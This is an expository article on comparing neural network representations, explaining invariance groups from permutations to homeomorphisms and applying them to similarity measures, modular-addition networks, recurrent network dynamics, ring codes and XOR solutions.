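# Nonlinear and topological invariance in comparing neural network representations

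## What does "the same up to a transformation" mean?

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, or vector, whose entries are the activations of the layer's units. The vectors that a layer produces for a set of inputs make up a representation of those inputs, and the function from input to vector is an encoding. Researchers who work on representational similarity study when two representations are alike, and how alike they are. The representations may come from successive layers of one network, from two networks, or from a network and a brain.

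Such comparisons are now routine, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, and researchers use them to decide which network designs to pursue and which accounts of a mental function to keep. But the two representations share no coordinates. Unit 12 in one network has no given counterpart in another, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights, and the layers may also differ in size. To call two representations the same, researchers must first decide which differences to ignore.

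### Scores and invariance

X is the activation matrix of one network, with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit. Row i is the activation vector for input i. Y is the second network's activation matrix for the same n inputs in the same order, with q columns. A similarity score is a function s that takes the pair (X, Y) and returns one number. Some measures return a distance instead, with 0 for a perfect match, but the logic is the same.

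The rows have to be chosen before the score is computed, and that choice can matter more than the score. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowel categories filled the rows, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. The effect under study, the lead of pre-trained audio models over plain spectral features, was only 0.0545.

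Once the matrices exist, the decision about what not to count takes the form of a set of transformations. A score is invariant to a group G of transformations if

s(X, Y) = s(g(X), h(Y)) for all g and h in G.

Here g applies one rule to every row of X, and h applies one rule to every row of Y. The two rules may differ because each network has its own coordinates. The distance ‖X − Y‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, fails this test for rotations because it changes when only one matrix is rotated, although applying the same rotation to both leaves it unchanged.

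For G to be a group, it must contain the map that does nothing, the composition of any two of its maps, and the inverse of each map, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) explains. If a map in G turns X into Y, its inverse turns Y back into X, so the relation is symmetric.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls two matrices equivalent under a group if some map in the group turns one into the other. An invariant score cannot distinguish equivalent matrices. If Y = g(X) for a map g in the group, applying g to only the second matrix leaves the score unchanged, so s(X, X) = s(X, g(X)) = s(X, Y), and Y scores against X exactly what X scores against itself. A larger group makes more pairs equivalent, so a score invariant to it distinguishes fewer pairs.

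Invariance to a group of maps doesn't guarantee that two matrices with a perfect score are related by a map in that group. For example, a score that returned 1 for every pair would be invariant to everything, and useless. Williams and colleagues therefore build distances that are zero if and only if some map in the group matches the two matrices.

### The ladder of groups

Six groups matter most here, and each contains the one before it.

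| Group | What its maps do | What every map in it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Reorder the units | Each vector's activation values, apart from their order |
| Orthogonal maps | Rotate and reflect | Distances and angles between vectors |
| Invertible linear maps | Also stretch and shear | Straight lines and midpoints |
| Diffeomorphisms | Bend smoothly, with a smooth inverse | Smoothness of curves and surfaces |
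| Homeomorphisms | Bend continuously, with a continuous inverse; corners allowed | Connectedness, loops and voids |
| All invertible maps | Move points anywhere, one to one | Only which inputs share a vector |

Two simple operations are separate from the ladder. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by one positive number, and translation adds one fixed vector to every row. An invertible linear map followed by a translation is an affine map, and affine maps are the most general group that Klabunde and colleagues list as typical for this field. The last three rows of the table go beyond affine maps to nonlinear ones.

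A homeomorphism need not be a diffeomorphism. For example, replacing every activation x with x³ is a homeomorphism because cubing and its inverse, the cube root, are both continuous. It is not a diffeomorphism because the cube root has a vertical slope at zero, so it is not smooth there. A map that swaps two points and leaves all others in place is invertible but not continuous, so it is not a homeomorphism.

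The four standard measures are all low on the ladder. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, repeats this for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Mixing the columns with an invertible matrix doesn't change the set of possible weighted sums, so CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. It is also invariant to translation. Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, so it is invariant to orthogonal maps.

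Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the overlap between two n × n tables, each holding the dot products between one network's representations of every pair of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced its linear form to the field. For matrices X and Y with centred columns, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). It is invariant to orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling. It has no broader invariance because two sets of vectors with the same table of dot products must differ by an orthogonal map, a classical fact on which *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) relies. Linear CKA therefore reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two representations match up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale.

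Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also builds one n × n table per network, usually of distances between inputs, and then correlates the two tables. Which transformations leave the score unchanged depends on the distance, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes. With Euclidean distance, orthogonal maps leave it unchanged. The neuroscientists who proposed RSA used the Pearson correlation between activation vectors. With that choice, permuting the neurons still leaves the score unchanged, but a rotation generally does not, because it changes the mean activation that the correlation subtracts from each vector.

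### Eight angles, three encodings

Take eight inputs, the angles 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and three networks with two units each. The first network encodes the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. The second network doubles the circle's first coordinate, which gives an ellipse. The third adds cos²θ to the circle's second coordinate, which bends the circle into a closed loop with a shallow dent at the top.

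The smallest group that identifies the ellipse with the circle is the group of invertible linear maps. Opposite points on the circle are always 2 apart, but on the ellipse the points for 0° and 180° are 4 apart, while those for 90° and 270° are 2 apart. No rotation or reflection can therefore map the circle to the ellipse, even with rescaling. The linear map that doubles the first coordinate does.

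No linear or affine map takes the circle to the bent loop. Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, and every pair of opposite points on the circle has the same midpoint, the centre, so the images of these pairs would also share a midpoint. On the loop, the points for 0° and 180° are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with midpoint (0, 1), while those for 90° and 270° are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with midpoint (0, 0). The map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) takes the circle to the loop, and both it and its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), are smooth. The smallest group on the ladder that relates the two shapes is therefore the diffeomorphisms.

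The scores for these eight points follow from the formulas. Procrustes distance here uses centred columns, and CCA is the mean of the squared correlations.

| Encoding of θ | Smallest group that identifies it with the circle | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle: (cos θ, sin θ) | Identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ellipse: (2 cos θ, sin θ) | Invertible linear maps | 1 | 0.86 | 2 |
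| Bent loop: (cos θ, sin θ + cos²θ) | Diffeomorphisms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1 |

The ellipse matches the circle perfectly under CCA, and the loop does not. The loop is closer to the circle than the ellipse is under both CKA and Procrustes distance. The loop needs a larger group of transformations than the ellipse does to match the circle exactly, but it differs little from the circle in ordinary distance. A score that is invariant only to orthogonal maps depends on the size of the difference, whether it comes from a stretch or a bend.

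Two more encodings require the two largest groups of transformations if θ ranges over every angle and not just eight. The first places θ where a ray in that direction meets the edge of a square. Only a homeomorphism can match this to the circle, because a diffeomorphism cannot turn a smooth curve into one with corners. The second cuts the circle open and lays the angles along a straight line from 0° to just short of 360°. The angles 359° and 0° are neighbours on the circle but sit at opposite ends of the line, so no continuous map carries the circle to the line, and only the group of all invertible maps remains. With just eight angles, the three largest groups cannot be distinguished, because a diffeomorphism of the plane can carry any eight distinct points to any other eight, in any order.

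### Which input goes where

Every comparison so far has been paired, meaning that the map had to send each input's vector in one network to the same input's vector in the other, such as the vector for 45° to the vector for 45°. CCA, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are all paired because they start by sampling both networks on the same finite set of inputs, as described in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026). An unpaired comparison ignores which input produced each vector and compares the shapes of the two sets of vectors.

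Paired and unpaired comparisons can disagree completely. Suppose the eight points on the circle stay the same, but each input is now assigned to the point at three times its own angle. The input 45° goes to 135°, 90° goes to 270°, 135° goes to 45° (three times 135° is a full turn plus 45°), and so on, with each point assigned to exactly one input. The set of vectors is unchanged, so any unpaired measure must give a perfect match. But the new columns have zero correlation with the old ones, so CCA and linear CKA are both exactly 0.

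Trained networks do something very similar. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied small networks that learn to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. In the standard account of these networks, a group of units places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/59, where the frequency f is a whole number that differs between trained networks. In three of the networks they plotted, f was 27, 17 and 21, so consecutive numbers sit about 165°, 104° and 128° apart. The circle is the same each time, but the inputs are in different places on it. The researchers relabelled the inputs to remove this difference before plotting the units' responses to pairs of numbers, and the three pictures then looked nearly identical.

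Topology-based measures can be paired or unpaired. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, class the Geometry Score and the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance as unpaired and Representation Topology Divergence as paired. They add that the unpaired measures often discriminate less well because they discard the pairing available whenever two networks process the same inputs.

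Other unpaired methods try to recover the pairing from the shapes alone. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compares similarity judgments for 93 colours from people with typical colour vision and from language models. The team searched for the matching of colours that best preserved the pattern of similarities, and used the colour labels only to count correct matches afterwards. Under ordinary paired RSA, the language model GPT-4 correlated with the human judgments at 0.77, and LAB, a standard formula for colour distance, at 0.71. The label-free search matched 91.4% of colours correctly for GPT-4 and 4.3% for LAB, where chance is about 1%. A paired correlation can be high because of broad structure, such as reds being near reds, while a label-free match succeeds only if the fine pattern of distances singles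 out each colour. The search is also hard to run, and the team kept the best of 500 attempts for each comparison.

When data are symmetric, an unpaired method cannot find a unique match, however well it searches. For example, eight evenly spaced points on a circle look the same after any of eight rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and eight reflections, so the method has sixteen equally good ways to assign the inputs. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) proves more generally that, for models of one data-generating process, the data determine the match if and only if they break all symmetries, which generic data do. Irregularity also helps in practice. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a method that infers the pairing and an orthogonal map together, and that recovers coarse correspondences in meaning between independently trained vision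 and language models without any paired examples.

At the very top of the ladder, where any invertible map is allowed, the result of a paired comparison depends on whether the encodings are injective. An encoding is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same vector. The circle, the ellipse and the bent loop are all injective. The first coordinate of the circle, cos θ, is not injective on its own, because 45° and 315° both give about 0.71. No invertible map can match that representation to the circle, since it would have to merge two points into one. An invertible map always exists between two injective encodings of the same inputs.

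## Why ignore nonlinear differences at all?

Researchers have good reasons to consider nonlinear maps, even though a standard that accepts every invertible map seems too permissive to use, since one always exists between two injective encodings. Networks that do the same task can get poor similarity scores from CCA, CKA and the other standard measures. The clearest examples come from networks small enough to analyze in detail.

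### Adding on a circle

The adding networks from the previous section work with remainders after division by 59, so they have 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs (a, b). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks learn at least two different algorithms for this task. Both start by placing the number a on the circle already described, at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59, so adding numbers becomes adding angles.

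In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates of the two points and combines the products using angle-sum formulas such as cos θₐ cos θᵦ − sin θₐ sin θᵦ = cos(θₐ + θᵦ). The result is the point on the circle at angle θₐ + θᵦ. The network then gives the highest score to the answer c whose angle is closest to θₐ + θᵦ.

The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. The network averages the two points, and the average lies inside the circle, either in the direction halfway between them or directly opposite. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line, which it can do with absolute values. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so the operation doubles the halved angle and gives the same result for opposite directions. Networks can easily build absolute values from their standard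 unit, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

In the Pizza algorithm, the average of the two numbers' points on the circle lies at distance |cos((θₐ − θᵦ)/2)| from the centre. If the points are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network's predictions, unlike a Clock network's, should therefore be less confident for some differences a − b than for others.

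Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two small transformers, networks in which an attention step mixes the input vectors. One had ordinary trainable attention, which computes the mixing weights from the inputs. The other had uniform attention, with fixed and equal weights. When they cut the uniform network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, against 75% for the Clock formula. The accuracy of the network with trainable attention did not depend on a − b. They also measured how symmetrically the outputs respond to small changes in the two input vectors, and the score was 99% for uniform attention and 33% for trainable attention.

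These results counted against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar internal mechanisms. In December 2025 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenged them. They examined the first layer after the attention step, in two networks that Zhong's team had released and in hundreds of new ones. Their starting point was an earlier finding that the value entering each ReLU in that layer is close to

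cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θᵦ + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. Expanding the cosines gives

cos θₐ cos φ − sin θₐ sin φ + cos θᵦ cos ψ − sin θᵦ sin ψ.

If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the terms combine, and the layer depends on only two numbers, cos θₐ + cos θᵦ and sin θₐ + sin θᵦ. These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, and they fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the layer depends on cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θᵦ and sin θᵦ separately, and these trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

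Betti numbers distinguish the shapes. They count, in order, a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. The last column of the table gives the number of different vectors assigned to the 3,481 input pairs.

| Shape | Vector for the pair (a, b) | Betti numbers | Distinct vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Clock, as first described) | (cos(θₐ + θᵦ), sin(θₐ + θᵦ)) | 1, 1, 0 | 59 |
| Disc | (cos θₐ + cos θᵦ, sin θₐ + sin θᵦ) | 1, 0, 0 | 1,770 |
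| Torus | (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θᵦ, sin θᵦ) | 1, 2, 1 | 3,481 |

Networks with trainable attention and networks with uniform attention both had the disc. In each one the team plotted, the first two principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, held over 99% of the variance. A plain network without attention that adds the two input vectors also had the disc. Only networks that concatenate the two input vectors, placing them end to end, learned the torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components. The team then trained 100 networks of each type at each of three depths and estimated the Betti numbers. In the first layer, the three designs that add the inputs mostly gave a disc, and the concatenating design gave a torus.

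The counts in the last column follow from the formulas. Two points on a circle can be recovered from their sum, up to order, unless they are exactly opposite. Since 59 is odd, no two of the 59 points are exactly opposite, so the disc gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same vector and merges no other pairs. That leaves 59 vectors for the pairs with a = b and 3,422 / 2 = 1,711 for the rest, or 1,770 in total. The torus gives all 3,481 pairs different vectors. An invertible map can match two representations only if they merge the same inputs, so no map on the ladder turns the disc into the torus. A linear map does carry the torus onto the disc, by adding its first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth, but that map has no inverse.

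These counts hold for the ideal shapes. In a trained network, the remaining 1% of the variance may still slightly separate (a, b) from (b, a).

The equivalence that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim is geometric as well as topological. Topology rules out the circle and the torus, but it can't show that two networks share this particular disc, because a point, a line segment and a solid ball have the same Betti numbers as a disc. The formula shows that they do. For networks with the same frequency f, it makes each layer a matrix multiplied by the same two numbers, so the layers differ only by an invertible linear map between two planes. For networks with different frequencies, one must also relabel the inputs. Neither case requires a nonlinear map between the planes.

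The two attention designs also differ in some respects. The team compared designs with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are equal. For the input pairs to which units respond most strongly, the discrepancy was 0.03 between the two attention designs and at least 0.17 between either of them and the concatenating design. But for the symmetry score of Zhong and colleagues, it was 0.77 between the two attention designs and 1.38 between the most different pair of designs. The team also found that some units in the networks with trainable attention carry an extra term that depends directly on a + b, as the Clock algorithm would predict. So the result establishes a shared representation in one layer, but the rest of the network may use it differently in the two designs.

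### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Nonlinear invariance matters more when comparing recurrent networks. A recurrent network has a state, a vector of activations that it updates at every time step from the previous state and the current input. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks and compare them with brain recordings.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the number of units, the penalty on large weights and the random seed. In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels and must keep outputting the latest pulse from each, so there are eight possible outputs.

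The researchers first used a version of CCA that discards low-variance directions to compare the networks' geometry. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function, although all of them had learned the task. In another of the three tasks, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network. A score with that property gives little information about whether two networks compute the same thing.

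They then compared the networks' fixed points, the states that the update rule leaves unchanged. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one per output, arranged like the corners of a cube. Nearby states move towards a stable fixed point, so the network can hold its answer there. Saddle points, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others, lay between the corners. They turned each network into a graph with fixed points as nodes, and found the links by nudging the network away from each fixed point 100 times and recording where it ended up. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

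This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the method can only compare graphs with equal numbers of nodes, so the team discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. The discarded networks were less than 10% of the total, but they are the ones that break the pattern. Second, in a task where the networks had to add up a noisy signal over time, the graphs still clustered by activation function.

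Dynamical systems theory has a strict definition of the idea behind this comparison. Suppose one system updates its state x to A(x) and another updates its state y to B(y). A topological conjugacy, in the textbook definition that *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) gives, is a homeomorphism h from the states of one system to the states of the other such that

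h(A(x)) = B(h(x)) for every state x.

Suppose an invertible map h translates the states of a system with update rule A into the states of a system with update rule B. The systems are conjugate if h is continuous in both directions and updating then translating always gives the same state as translating then updating, so h must fit the dynamics as well as the states. If A leaves x in place, then B(h(x)) = h(A(x)) = h(x), so B leaves h(x) in place. Conjugate systems therefore have the same number of fixed points, and the continuity of h and its inverse ensures that stable fixed points correspond to stable ones. Conjugate systems have similar fixed-point graphs, but similar graphs do not prove conjugacy.

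A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the kind of map. Let A(x) = x/2, so that every state decays towards 0.

- The system B(y) = y/8 also decays to 0, only faster. The map h(x) = x³ is a topological conjugacy between the two, because (x/2)³ = x³/8.
- The system B(y) = 2y pushes every state except 0 away from 0. No homeomorphism conjugates it with A, because 0 is stable in one and unstable in the other.
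- If h need not be continuous, even that pair matches. Take h(x) = 1/x, with h(0) = 0. Then h(x/2) = 2/x = 2h(x), and a system that settles down counts as the same as one that blows up.

If h must be a diffeomorphism, meaning a smooth map with a smooth inverse, the rate of decay also matters, so x/2 no longer matches y/8. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) requires such a map. For linear systems, this groups together matrices with the same eigenvalues, which are the rates at which a system grows or shrinks along its special directions.

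Finding h for two trained networks is hard, and later work has tried to approximate it. The most widely used tool is Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). For each network, it estimates a matrix that maps activity at one time step to the next. It then measures the smallest difference between the two matrices that can be reached by rotating or reflecting one of them. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA on the grounds that it assesses a network's topological structure and ignores differences in geometry.

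Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) proved in *Beyond DSA* that a match under DSA is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. One counterexample to sufficiency compares two systems whose states are endless sequences of symbols, with two possible symbols in the first system and three in the second. Each step shifts the sequence by one place, so a sequence that repeats every n places returns to itself after n steps. There are 2ⁿ such sequences in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second, so the systems cannot be conjugate. Yet the infinite matrices that describe them are the same up to the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation.

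DSA can also report a difference between systems that are conjugate. Godara and colleagues rewrote a simple contraction in smoothly distorted coordinates, which preserves conjugacy. As the distortion grew, the DSA distance (scaled for the size of the matrices) rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own method considers only alignments that come from an actual map between states, and its distance stayed below about 0.08. However, they had given it a family of candidate maps that contained the right one, and with real networks nobody knows that family in advance.

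*DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) trains an invertible network to serve as h. This h must match the paths that states follow but not their speed along them, which is slightly weaker than conjugacy. *DFORM* also scores how well the directions of motion agree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Strict equivalence can change abruptly, because a small change to a system can create or destroy a fixed point while barely changing the motion anywhere.

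In a test on 30 oscillators, each paired with a copy in linearly scrambled coordinates, the method found a match above 0.99 for 22 pairs, although a perfect match existed for all 30. The flexible map can also overstate similarity. When one system has a single fixed point and the other has three, the trained map sometimes sends the simpler system into a small region of the other, where the two do agree. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the score in both directions and keep the lower value.

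Whether all networks share the same fixed points depends on the task and on how thoroughly the networks are tested. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three other tasks, two on timing and one on comparing two pulses. For each task, the networks fell into a handful of groups with different graphs. In the comparison task, some networks remembered the first pulse as a nearly still state and others as a repeating cycle of states. Turner and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2019 study to the tasks and to their use of inputs outside the training range, which revealed differences that did not show up in ordinary trials.

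The memory task also has other solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained standard networks, then trained new ones with a penalty if a linear map could predict a standard network's activity from theirs. One of the penalised networks had no stable fixed point at any of the eight outputs and relied on oscillating activity. Another had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, all of them unstable. Both performed the task with slight imperfections in their output. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the eight stable fixed points, but the task does not require them. If it did, finding them in two networks would show only that both networks can perform the task.

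### Codes that differ by an offset

The last case is a difference that has no effect on the task. A stimulus, such as an arrow on a dial, can point in any direction, and four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or with 0 if the cosine is negative. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* examines what happens when all four preferred directions rotate by the same angle.

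Shifting the code by any offset loses no information about the stimulus. Subtracting the opposite neuron's response from a neuron's own restores the full cosine, including its negative values. Two such differences give the stimulus's coordinates along two perpendicular axes, and a linear readout can rotate these to any orientation. More generally, for every task in which rotating the stimulus rotates the correct answer, a shifted code with a correspondingly shifted readout has exactly the same average error as the original, provided that all directions are equally common.

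The similarity table does change with the offset, for example for the stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. At offset 0°, each stimulus drives exactly one neuron, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is 0. At offset 45°, each stimulus drives two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring stimuli share a neuron, so their dot product is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82 for these four stimuli. The codes therefore come out as clearly different under a measure that ignores only rotations and scale, even though they are equally good for every symmetric task.

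Allowing any invertible linear map still does not make the two codes match. At offset 45°, the vectors for 0° and 180° have the same midpoint as the vectors for 90° and 270°, but at offset 0° the two midpoints differ. Affine maps preserve midpoints, so no invertible affine map can turn one code into the other. Each code's path also has a corner wherever a neuron switches on, which happens at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° for one offset and at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° for the other. Diffeomorphisms preserve corners, so none can match the codes over the whole ring of stimuli. A homeomorphism can, since each code traces a closed loop that never crosses itself.

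The two codes can also be matched by rotating the stimuli, without any map between activation vectors. This works because changing the offset leaves every point of the loop in place and changes only which stimulus each point represents. This case therefore supports ignoring one well-defined nonlinear difference, the one produced by rotating the stimulus, but it doesn't by itself support ignoring every continuous distortion.

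The size of the effect depends on the number of neurons. When each neuron responds to half the ring and the number of neurons, n, is a multiple of four, the entries of the table vary with the offset by (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen, so the effect hardly matters in a large population of broadly tuned neurons. It does matter when tuning is narrow, and it can matter after training. In one simulation, ordinary training aligned 15 neurons with four shared directions, and in another, a penalty on total activity silenced all but four neurons.

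The effect also appeared in networks trained on images. In the same study, 1,000 small networks learned to reproduce one handwritten character shown at 180 angles, and each network's offset was estimated from its tuning curves. The similarity between two test angles correlated with the absolute size of the offset (0.76), while the reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). CKA between two networks fell steeply as their offsets moved apart (correlation −0.91). Standard pretrained vision models also gave different tables when an image was rotated, but this is weaker evidence, because those models learned to recognise objects, a task in which upright and upside-down images may not be equivalent.

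Removing this dependence requires knowing the symmetry, which may be unknown in natural data. The study suggests measures that use the pullback metric and follow distances along the set of stimuli as a possible remedy, but these need full knowledge of how the stimuli are distributed.

### Matches that could have failed

In all three cases, the claim that two networks share a shape could have been false. A network that computed the Clock's circle in its first layer would have had one loop and 59 distinct vectors, and the concatenating networks did fail to match the others. Some of Turner's recurrent networks had a cycle where others had still points. If the ring code had three neurons 120° apart instead of four neurons, the stimuli at 20° and −20° would drive only the neuron at 0°, and drive it equally. The code would respond identically to both stimuli, so no invertible map could match it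 to the four-neuron code.

Each comparison could have failed for a different reason. For the adding networks, the match depended on which inputs the layer merges and on an explicit formula for the shape. For the recurrent networks, the map had to respect how states change over time. The ring code has the weakest safeguard, because any two continuous codes that represent every direction differently will match under a homeomorphism, however else they differ.

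## Why does allowing every invertible map make injective encodings identical?

The proof that any two injective encodings are related by an invertible map takes a few lines. It doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks, training or tasks, so it applies equally to a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers.

Let S be a set of inputs, and let f and g be two encodings of S, whose vectors may differ in length. The image of f, written f(S), is the set of vectors that f produces. If f is injective, each vector v in f(S) comes from exactly one input, and f⁻¹(v) denotes that input. Define

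h(v) = g(f⁻¹(v)) for every v in f(S).

The map h sends each vector v in f(S) to g(x), where x is the one input that produced v, so h(f(x)) = g(x) for every input x. It reaches every vector in g(S), because each of them is g(x) for some x. Different vectors in f(S) come from different inputs, so if g is also injective, h sends them to different vectors in g(S). So h is invertible, and its inverse is w → f(g⁻¹(w)).

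When every invertible map is allowed, a paired comparison therefore gives a vacuous equivalence, because any two encodings count as the same if both are injective. Whether trained networks are injective is a separate question.

The formula for h also shows that h contains the differences between the two encodings. Suppose f leaves the inputs unchanged, so the first representation is the raw pixels. Then f⁻¹ also leaves them unchanged, and h is g. If the second representation is the tenth layer of an injective network, h is the first ten layers of that network, and the comparison ignores all the computation they perform. Allowing every invertible map also causes trouble when researchers test a match by intervening on a network's activations.

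### Merged inputs

Encodings that are not injective merge some inputs, meaning that they give them the same vector. The general rule is that an invertible map matches two representations if and only if the encodings merge the same inputs:

f(x) = f(x′) exactly when g(x) = g(x′), for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If an invertible map h satisfies h(f(x)) = g(x) for every x, then f and g merge the same inputs, because applying h to both sides of f(x) = f(x′) gives g(x) = g(x′), and applying its inverse to the second equation gives back the first. Conversely, suppose that f and g merge the same inputs. For each vector v in f(S), pick any input x with f(x) = v and set h(v) = g(x). The choice of x doesn't matter, because g maps all such inputs to the same vector. Swapping f and g in this construction gives the inverse of h.

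An encoding groups together the inputs it maps to the same point, and this grouping is the only property that every invertible map preserves. Four inputs can be grouped in 15 ways, so every encoding of four inputs, in any number of dimensions, falls into one of 15 classes. The injective encodings all share one class because each puts every input in its own group.

If f merges fewer inputs than g, a map from f(S) to g(S) still exists, but there is no map from g(S) to f(S). In the adding networks, for example, the torus maps to the disc but not the reverse.

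The four inputs of the XOR problem show both cases. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, built two small ReLU networks for it by hand. One has a single layer of two units, which compute

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

The other has a layer of four units followed by a layer of two. The last row of the table comes from a familiar third solution, with units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

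| Representation | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Merged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | None |
| Four-unit layer | (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) | None |
| Layer after the four-unit layer | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0,0) with (1,1) |
| Difference units | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0,0) with (1,1) |
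| Sum units | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0,1) with (1,0) |

The raw inputs and the four-unit layer both represent each of the four inputs differently, so an invertible map matches them. But a later layer can compute XOR more easily from the four-unit layer. The activations in that layer add up to 5 when the XOR answer is 0 and to 4 when it is 1, so one threshold on their sum gives the answer, whereas no straight line separates the two answers in the raw inputs.

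The difference units match the layer that follows the four-unit layer, because both merge (0,0) with (1,1). Swapping the coordinates of one and doubling them gives the other. The two networks merge these inputs differently. In the single-layer network, both units are off for (0,0) and for (1,1). In the two-layer network, (0,0) and (1,1) activate different units in the first layer, and the second layer maps the two resulting vectors to the same point. The final vectors alone don't show which way a network merged the inputs.

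The difference units and the sum units both solve XOR and both produce three distinct vectors, but they do not match when compared input by input. A map from the first to the second would have to send (0, 0) to (0, 0) for one input and to (2, 1) for another. A map in the opposite direction would have to send (1, 0) to two different vectors. An unpaired comparison does match them, because each side has three separate points that can be matched in any order. Flipping the second bit of every input also turns one pattern of merged inputs into the other. A paired comparison that allows every invertible map therefore still detects which inputs a network has merged.

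### Continuous and smooth encodings

It seems natural to rescue the comparison by requiring h to be continuous. For most networks this changes nothing, because h is continuous already.

The condition on the inputs is compactness, which for a set of vectors means that the set is bounded and contains its boundary. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 form such a set. If S is compact and f and g are continuous and injective, then h is a homeomorphism from f(S) to g(S). The proof first shows that if vectors f(x₁), f(x₂), … converge to f(x), then the inputs x₁, x₂, … converge to x. If they did not, by compactness infinitely many of them would converge to some other input x*, and by continuity their vectors would converge to f(x*). But the same vectors converge to f(x), so f(x*) = f(x), which contradicts injectivity. Therefore f⁻¹ is continuous, and so is h, which applies f⁻¹ and then g. The same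 argument with f and g exchanged shows that h⁻¹ is continuous.

Beshkov uses this fact to prove that a ReLU network on a compact input space is a homeomorphism onto its image if and only if it is injective. Such a network can therefore change the topology of its inputs only by merging some of them. When it merges inputs, its image is homeomorphic to the input space with the merged points glued together. Two continuous encodings that merge the same inputs produce the same glued space, so a homeomorphism maps one to the other. For continuous encodings of a compact input space, the top two rows of the ladder, homeomorphisms and all invertible maps, therefore give the same result in every paired comparison.

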